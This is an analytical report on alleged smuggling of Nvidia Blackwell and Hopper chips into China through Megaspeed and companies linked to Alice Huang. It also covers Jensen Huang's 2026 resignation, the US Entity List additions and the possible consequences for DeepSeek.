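Megaspeed's imports can't easily account for all 240,000 chips reported by The Information. Even if every chip it imported by late 2025 had gone on to China, about 104,000 more would have had to arrive through another route or at a later date. That gap fits The Information's description of a wider network of companies. According to Stanciuc, a separate Financial Times investigation also concluded that the network had moved Nvidia chips into China. That investigation makes the general claim more credible but doesn't provide a second count of the chips.

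### Megaspeed's Blackwell orders

Megaspeed's records are the best evidence that a company from Alice Huang's circle dealt in Blackwell hardware on a large scale. One entry records a $1.52 billion order by Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, for 440 Blackwell systems. Another records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, though AsiaOne's account doesn't name the chips in them. The two entries make up the $3.6 billion of Alibaba money in the records. This is separate from the $3.6 billion of Chinese state funding that the New York Times traced to firms tied to Alice Huang's family.

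Both entries work out to about $3.45 million per system. That is far too much for an eight-chip server but reasonable for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, at about $48,000 per chip. If the 440 systems were racks of this kind, they would hold about 31,700 Blackwell chips. The 615 systems were probably racks too, since they cost nearly the same per system.

The records also include an $804 million order for GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The supplier was evidently Aivres, the American server maker that Inspur partly owned. The order would buy about 230 racks at $3.45 million each. Megaspeed may have ordered them to fill part of Apex's order, in which case the $13.3 billion total counts them twice.

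The documents don't show Blackwell chips or any other hardware reaching China, and they don't identify the final users. The Apex entries amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad, so the customer would have used the chips over the internet. An internal approval proves only that Megaspeed's managers agreed to a contract, not that the machines arrived.

Megaspeed had evidently learned how to find Blackwell suppliers, negotiate with them and get customers to pay billions in advance. It is less certain that the Litong group could draw on that experience in October 2026, since Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

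### The rack in Shanghai

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported the first public evidence of Blackwell chips at a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang, citing documents that lenders and borrowers had filed with Chinese regulators. The site was the Yangtze River Delta Project, the Shanghai complex where Century Litong has rented out servers.

Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, to secure a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The rack's serial number appeared in documents filed that same month. Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built the rack, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

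Shanghai Kezhan, which has a parent company in Tokyo, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. The Business Times reported that the lender was a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips.

The bank lent Shuoyao about four times the value of a GB300 rack, which is about 24 million yuan at the price in Megaspeed's records. Restricted chips cost more in China, but probably not four times as much. Shuoyao may have pledged other equipment or offered other guarantees, so the size of the loan doesn't reliably show how much Blackwell hardware it had.

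The serial number is good evidence that the rack exists and that Gigabyte made it. It is slightly weaker evidence of where the rack was, because a dishonest borrower could pledge a machine it doesn't have. But a bank has an obvious reason to check its collateral, and Gigabyte's response makes a mistake less likely. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reported that Gigabyte said on November 30 that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*, the company said the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that it didn't know how it got there.

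Gigabyte said it had shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence, EconoTimes reported. That licence wouldn't have allowed anybody to send them on to China. *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gigabyte also believed it had made further small shipments to the same customer, and said it would stop shipping if it found the customer had broken their agreement. Gigabyte did not name the customer. Megaspeed had projects in Malaysia, but so do many other data-centre companies, and no published evidence connects Megaspeed to this rack.

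Shuoyao's reply comes closest to connecting the rack with Alice Huang's circle. Stan reported that the company described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Shuoyao acknowledged some business with Megaspeed without explaining what it was. It could have involved chips, rent, technical services or shared customers.

Nobody has reported that the Litong group owned, sold or installed the equipment. Shuoyao and Kezhan are separate companies, and a data centre can have many tenants. The filings, as reported, do not mention DeepSeek as a buyer or user. The Yangtze River Delta Project could evidently house Blackwell hardware, but anyone wanting to use these machines would have had to deal with the firms that owned them.

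### Loans against older servers

Reuters found much more equipment in Century Litong's own dealings. On November 25, 2026, it reported that companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates had listed up to $270 million of AI servers and modules, plus $31 million of networking gear, in a Chinese central-bank registry of assets used to secure financing. The $301 million total is the equipment's value, not the amount borrowed. China Money Network noted that the total doesn't necessarily represent new or separate purchases, since a company can refinance machines it already owns.

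Most of the $270 million comes from five leases that Century Litong arranged between May and December 2024. They covered up to 512 servers with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan, about $200 million. Four of the leases placed equipment at the Yangtze River Delta site. The rest is 252 "AI computing modules" that a related company, Wuhu Century Longteng, pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan. Alice Huang's sister controlled that company until early 2026. The documents don't give the modules' location.

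The records don't establish that any of the servers contained chips barred from China, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). But one lease describes 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 in all, and computing power of "989 PFLOPs" (petaflops), or just under one petaflop per chip. Nvidia's published speed for both of its Hopper chips, the H100 and the H200, is 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so whoever filled in the form probably multiplied that number by a round thousand chips or copied it with the wrong unit. Either way, these were almost certainly full-speed Hopper chips.

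They could still have entered China legally. Until late 2023, Nvidia sold a version of the H100 there, called the H800, without a licence. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly to satisfy the export rules of the time. Century Litong was founded in June 2023, so it had a few months to buy new H800s before Washington ended licence-free sales. It could also have leased machines that somebody else had imported earlier.

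The 2024 leases are very unlikely to include Blackwell chips, which Nvidia had barely begun to ship by the end of that year. The 252 modules are recent enough to contain them, but their price suggests they don't. They cost about $278,000 each, close to what Sharetronic paid for its mostly Hopper servers. In mid-2025, dealers in China were charging up to $489,000 for a server with Blackwell B200 chips, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. This comparison assumes that a module is roughly equivalent to a server, which the published accounts don't confirm.

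A separate inventory at the Shanghai site lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards, which link servers into one large computer. Nvidia's standard design for H100 servers gives each chip its own card, so these would be enough for about 10,000 chips. Somebody at the site was building, or planning, a cluster large enough to train serious models, although the inventory doesn't show that the chips were there.

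The leased servers would hold about 4,100 chips if each had eight, less than 2% of the 240,000 in The Information's investigation. This doesn't contradict the larger figure, because the registry covers only equipment used to secure financing, and firms moving restricted chips would have good reason to keep them out of it. But public filings confirm only a small part of the hardware business attributed to the group, and none of that part is known to involve Blackwell chips.

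### What Nvidia and Megaspeed say about diversion

Nvidia told the New York Times in 2025 that it had done due diligence on Megaspeed and found no evidence of illegal diversion. It considered Megaspeed Singaporean rather than Chinese and said it complied with US export law, World Trade Scanner reported. After Bloomberg found the Shanghai rack, Nvidia said all its transactions had followed the laws in force at the time, according to 中财网's *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026). In the December story on Megaspeed's records, a spokesperson said that Nvidia's "policy is to comply with export control restrictions" and that the company was cooperating with congressional investigations.

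The replies about Nvidia's own compliance don't rule out diversion, because Nvidia can legally sell a chip to a company in Singapore and that company or a later owner can still send it to China. Nvidia's claim to have found no diversion is more relevant, but its value depends on how many chips Nvidia checked. Nvidia's records list roughly 86,000 units for Megaspeed, 50,000 fewer than in the customs data.

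A gap of that size could have innocent explanations. Megaspeed could have bought some machines through server makers such as Aivres, and Nvidia might not have recorded those sales as Megaspeed's. Customs data may also count a machine again when it crosses a second border. But if Nvidia checked only the units in its own records, it learned nothing about the other 50,000.

Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Its denial concerns its own operations, so it could be true even if other companies in the network brought chips into China. Megaspeed did not respond to Reuters about the $13.3 billion of contracts, and Century Litong and its parent Lettall did not respond about the leased servers.

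### Could the group have delivered?

The Litong group could have housed Blackwell chips for DeepSeek fairly easily. Century Litong already rented out servers at a large Shanghai site, had lenders willing to finance equipment, and had customers who paid for computing power. But a rack like Shuoyao's needs liquid cooling and more than 100 kilowatts of electricity, which an older data centre may not be able to provide. The filings don't show whether Shuoyao's rack was running, so it is unclear whether the site could cool and power it.

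Getting the chips would have been harder, though not clearly impossible for the group. Dealers in China began selling B200 servers in large quantities in May 2025. One dealer received at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each, according to the press report that gave the $489,000 price. Each server was about the size of a large suitcase and weighed close to 150 kilograms with packaging. Jensen Huang's argument that Blackwell equipment is too big to smuggle is much less convincing for these servers than for a 1,500-kilogram rack.

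The group could therefore have bought Blackwell chips inside China without importing any itself. That would have made its promise easier to keep but less valuable, because DeepSeek could have gone to the same dealers. To be worth a place in the funding round, the group would have needed to offer better prices, larger quantities or more reliable deliveries than DeepSeek could get on its own.

The evidence is weakest on the number of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 4,000 Blackwell chips in December 2025. Doubling that would take 56 racks, weighing about 84 tonnes in total, or 500 eight-chip servers. Megaspeed recorded orders several times that size, but for data centres abroad. Public filings place only one Blackwell rack and one Blackwell server at the Shanghai site. If The Information is right that the network brought in 240,000 chips, mostly Hoppers, it could plausibly have brought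 in a few thousand Blackwells too.

When the group reportedly invested in DeepSeek, it could probably deliver less than its past performance suggests. Megaspeed placed its big orders in 2024 and 2025. By October 2026, Singapore had barred Alice Huang from returning, and US investigators had been looking into Megaspeed for at least a year. Suppliers who had once been happy to deal with her companies would have had good reason to be more careful.

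None of this evidence shows that the Litong group supplied DeepSeek. DeepSeek was reportedly using Blackwell chips in December 2025, but no one has publicly identified who sold them. The Information reported that the group invested in order to become DeepSeek's supplier of Blackwell chips, which suggests that it wasn't one already.

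## What followed for Jensen Huang, Nvidia and the firms?

Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on the morning of November 12, 2026, before The Information published its DeepSeek story, and returned as chief executive 11 days later. On November 23 the US government put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. It did not list DeepSeek or Century Litong, but export rules that took effect the same month make it harder for any Chinese developer to use Nvidia's best chips abroad.

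### Two weeks of reports

The scandal began on October 29, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. Accounts differ on the date, but *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ChinaTechNews, linked to a New York Times page with October 29 in its address. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) also fits that date, since it described a two-week scandal on the day he left.

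On Sunday, November 8, Jensen Huang admitted an extramarital affair in a statement, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. President Trump announced the same day that the FBI was investigating. Trump also said that Huang had "done an amazing job for our country" and had told him he did not know the woman was a spy, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed the spying claim the next day.

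Nvidia's board had started its own inquiry earlier in November, led by independent directors with outside lawyers, into whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted Jensen Huang. The board said at the time that it had confidence in him. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or company secrets, but that the inquiry would examine all available information. The directors could determine whether he had been targeted without examining whether the relationship made it easier for Alice Huang's companies to get chips.

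On November 11 the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had also had an affair with a senior Nvidia executive who reported to him. The Associated Press could not independently confirm this. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the board met that day to consider removing him.

The second report probably did more to end his position than the first, since the board had stood by him after the spying allegation. A chief executive's affair with a subordinate raises questions about her pay and promotion, and about the company's legal exposure, that directors have to deal with whether or not anyone was spying. This is a guess from the timing, because Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation.

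### The morning of November 12

Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her finance job. Harvey Jones, a board member who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. The board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

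Jensen Huang kept his shares, about 3.61% of Nvidia. They were worth roughly $145 billion at a company valuation of $4 trillion and made him its fourth-largest investor. A stake that large would have made him hard for the board to ignore even out of office.

The share price fell sharply that morning and then recovered much of the loss, so the size of the fall depends on when it was measured. The figures for the open and midday come from Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026), which compared several news organisations.

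| Time on November 12 | Fall in Nvidia's share price |
|---|---|
| Before the market opened | More than 10% |
| At the open | 14% (Associated Press) or 12% (NBC News) |
| Early trading | More than 12% |
| Around midday | About 4% |

Reuters calculated that the early fall put Nvidia on course to lose about $500 billion in value, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). By the same calculation, the midday fall amounted to about $170 billion.

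Investors seem to have decided fairly quickly that Nvidia could manage without Jensen Huang for a while. Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, told Reuters that Nvidia's technology plans were largely visible for the next several years. Feldman was more worried about execution, because Huang had coordinated an extremely complicated system of suppliers and customers.

### Could the DeepSeek story have contributed?

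The DeepSeek story came too late to cause Huang's resignation. *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO* (Mills, 2026) reported the resignation at 8:53 a.m. New York time, and The Information already called him Nvidia's "former CEO" in its DeepSeek summary. The Information also appears to number its articles in sequence. The image address for its *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, Creating Uncertainty for the AI Sector* contains 18159, and the one for the DeepSeek story contains 18160. An editor might assign a number before publication, so the numbering adds only a little to the other evidence.

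The story could have mattered before it was published, since reporters usually ask a company for comment first, and Nvidia may have heard about the DeepSeek claim on November 11 or earlier. But the board was already considering his removal over two alleged affairs, one of them with a suspected spy. A Chinese company's small investment in another Chinese company seems unlikely to have changed many directors' minds.

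The story was more relevant to the people investigating Nvidia and Alice Huang's circle. Most of the earlier allegations concerned chips that had reached China in previous years through Megaspeed or the wider network. The Information's account described events in the autumn of 2026, long after American investigators had questioned Alice Huang. If it is right, someone in the Litong group was still offering restricted chips to a leading Chinese developer despite the scrutiny. A prosecutor would find that more useful than another estimate of past shipments.

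### How Nvidia treated Megaspeed

The relationship matters to Nvidia's legal position mainly because Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner, which gave it priority access to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could share responsibility for the violation if Jensen Huang had helped Megaspeed get chips while knowing they would go to China, but simply liking a customer would not be an export offence.

The best public chronology comes from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), which issued a joint statement on November 16:

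- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation of Megaspeed after noticing suspicious activity.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
- That same month, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed "CEO Alice Huang".

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about two months of the request for records. This is evidence against the idea that Jensen Huang could protect Alice Huang's company indefinitely, but it is weak evidence about whether he protected it earlier. Megaspeed had reportedly bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware in roughly the year before the ban, and Nvidia may have acted only because investigators were asking questions.

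When the New York Times reported on Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia said it had found no evidence of illegal diversion. By then, it had refused to sell to Megaspeed for about four months. The refusal doesn't contradict the statement, since a seller may drop a customer as a precaution without proof of wrongdoing. But people who heard only the statement would have thought Nvidia was much more comfortable with Megaspeed than it was.

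The departments called Alice Huang the chief executive of Megaspeed in June 2025. This supports the employees who said she kept running the company after resigning as a director, and is consistent with the company's account that she left that August.

If Nvidia kept the ban in place, a plan made in October 2026 to supply DeepSeek could not have relied on Megaspeed ordering Blackwell chips directly from Nvidia. The Litong group would have needed another buyer, a server maker willing to sell to it, or dealers inside China. The departments did not explain whether Nvidia's list also applied to the server makers that build its chips into racks.

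### The criminal investigation

The Justice Department took over after the June 2025 inspection and is conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

Prosecutors often ask regulators to hold back, because a second set of interviews can alert suspects or produce conflicting testimony, so the pause isn't necessarily suspicious. But it was long. Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for 17 months after American agents had visited its offices, and Senator Maria Cantwell challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reported. The departments said they were publishing their chronology partly to correct inaccurate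 reporting. Commerce listed Megaspeed one week later, so public pressure likely affected the timing.

No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of November 11. On November 16 the departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". They added that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, so a general reluctance to bring such cases doesn't explain the lack of charges here.

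Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed, but the authorities barred Alice Huang from returning to Singapore because she had given the police inaccurate information, according to Straits Times headlines that cited the home affairs ministry. The police finding is the most favourable official one for her so far, but it doesn't clear her under American law. The police were looking for breaches of Singapore's laws, and a shipment can violate US export controls without breaking those.

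### Seven companies on the Entity List

BIS filed the Entity List rule on November 23 and applied it that day, two days before its formal publication, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). This gave the companies no time to stock up.

The seven entities were chosen for the Entity List by a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS cited a risk of diversion but did not cite proof that it had occurred.

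Three of the companies are in Singapore, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026): Megaspeed, its reported buyer Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions. The others are MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, which BIS lists under Malaysia, and Megaspeed's Thai company. Apex is the Alibaba subsidiary behind the large Blackwell order in Megaspeed's records. Alibaba denies diverting chips.

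Sellers now need a licence to send these companies anything that US export rules cover, including spare parts as well as AI chips, and BIS will normally refuse. Megaspeed can keep running the chips it already has, but a data centre constantly needs replacement cables, power supplies and network cards, many of them American or made with American technology. Its machines should therefore become less reliable over time, even if nobody seizes them.

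Megaspeed had already said on November 12, in its first statement since the scandal broke, that it took US export law "extremely seriously" and had hired an American law firm to check its compliance and take a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Tan Yong Pong, its chairman and chief executive, signed the statement. The company had a lot to lose, since its assets had grown about 90-fold in a year to almost $3 billion by the end of 2024, and its revenue had risen from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024.

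The listing cuts the Litong group off from a well-connected relative abroad but does not formally affect its Chinese firms. Century Litong still needs a licence to buy Blackwell chips legally, as it did before November 23. But suppliers can no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of Washington's concerns about companies around Alice Huang. Gigabyte's promise to cut off its Malaysian customer if the customer had broken their agreement suggests that server makers were already becoming more careful.

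### Which steps reach DeepSeek?

None of the main American steps specifically targeted the reported investment. Only the new licensing rules clearly affect DeepSeek, and they do so because it is Chinese.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Main target | Connection to DeepSeek or the Litong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 8 | Trump announces an FBI investigation | The spying allegation | Neither mentioned in the Associated Press account |
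| November 16 | Joint statement by Commerce and Justice | Megaspeed | Names neither |
| November 19 | New licensing rules take effect | Chips for South-east Asia and remote use by Chinese companies | Apply to DeepSeek and the group's Chinese firms |
| November 23 | Entity List additions | Megaspeed and six other firms | Lists neither |
| Around December 1 | Closed session of a House committee | Jensen Huang's account | Questions asked in private |

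Investigators may still have looked into the story. Criminal investigators rarely announce new lines of inquiry, and the joint statement came only four days after The Information published. But a promise made in China between Chinese companies is much harder for American officials to investigate than sales by a Singapore company they could send agents to.

### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang was leading Nvidia again when he gave a five-page statement to the House Select Committee on China. Morales (2026), in *Jensen Huang says he didn’t know Alice Huang was a spy*, reported on December 1 that he denied knowing Alice Huang was a spy and denied involvement in chip smuggling. Much of the statement was about his life, Nvidia's history and his views on the use of American AI hardware around the world.

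His account matches what Trump said he had heard from him three weeks earlier. That consistency is weak evidence of innocence, since a person with something to hide would also keep to one story. It matters more that he gave this account to a congressional investigation, where knowingly lying is a federal crime even without an oath. He took a greater risk than he would have by saying the same thing to a reporter.

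Even if he was unaware of any spying and had no part in smuggling, as he says, he could still have given her company special treatment or missed warning signs that a more careful executive would have noticed. His statement also does not establish that she was a spy, which Beijing denies.

It also doesn't settle whether he knew about the DeepSeek investment, because buying shares isn't smuggling. The Information did not claim in its headline or summary that he knew, and mentioned him there only because of his relationship with Alice Huang. He might have learned of the deal from her if she knew about it, but even her part in the investment is unclear.

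Committee members still have reason to ask Jensen Huang about it. He spent years urging Washington to let Nvidia sell more to China, and won Trump's approval for the H200. He could argue that legal sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business away from smugglers. His opponents can now answer that a company linked to a woman close to him was reportedly offering DeepSeek the Blackwell chips that Washington had decided to withhold.

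### Chips for Chinese developers

Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in South-east Asia probably lost the most in November, because of the licensing rules that took effect on November 19. Rules this complicated usually take months to write, so the scandal may have sped them up but probably did not cause them.

Alibaba is more exposed than DeepSeek. Its subsidiary is on the Entity List, and its reported supplier can't easily replace or add machines. Developers that used Megaspeed will have to look for other companies to rent from, most of which now face the same licensing rules. DeepSeek told investors that it built its own clusters, so losing a rental company abroad would do it less direct harm.

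DeepSeek could still suffer indirectly. If smugglers have been bringing Blackwell chips to China through South-east Asia, closer checks there should make the chips scarcer and more expensive. The Litong group's reported promise would then be more valuable to DeepSeek but harder to keep.

DeepSeek had begun preparing for a future with fewer Nvidia chips before the affair became public. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei on the design of future AI chips. A tighter Nvidia supply would make that work more urgent, but it won't help much in the short run because a chip usually takes years to go from early plans to mass production.

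### DeepSeek's planned listing

The American measures don't prevent DeepSeek from listing its shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, which it reportedly hopes to do in 2027. Even being on the Entity List would not rule that out, since the Chinese chip designer Hygon went public there in 2022, three years after the United States put it on the list.

An investor with hidden owners could cause more trouble. Since 2021, China's securities regulator has required companies to clear up any proxy shareholdings before they apply to list. DeepSeek would have little to fix if someone in the Litong group bought into the second funding round openly, as Lettall did through Monolith's fund. If the group used a proxy, DeepSeek and its bankers would have to find the real owner and end the arrangement. Kang Wei's reported use of at least nine proxies would give them good reason to check for one.
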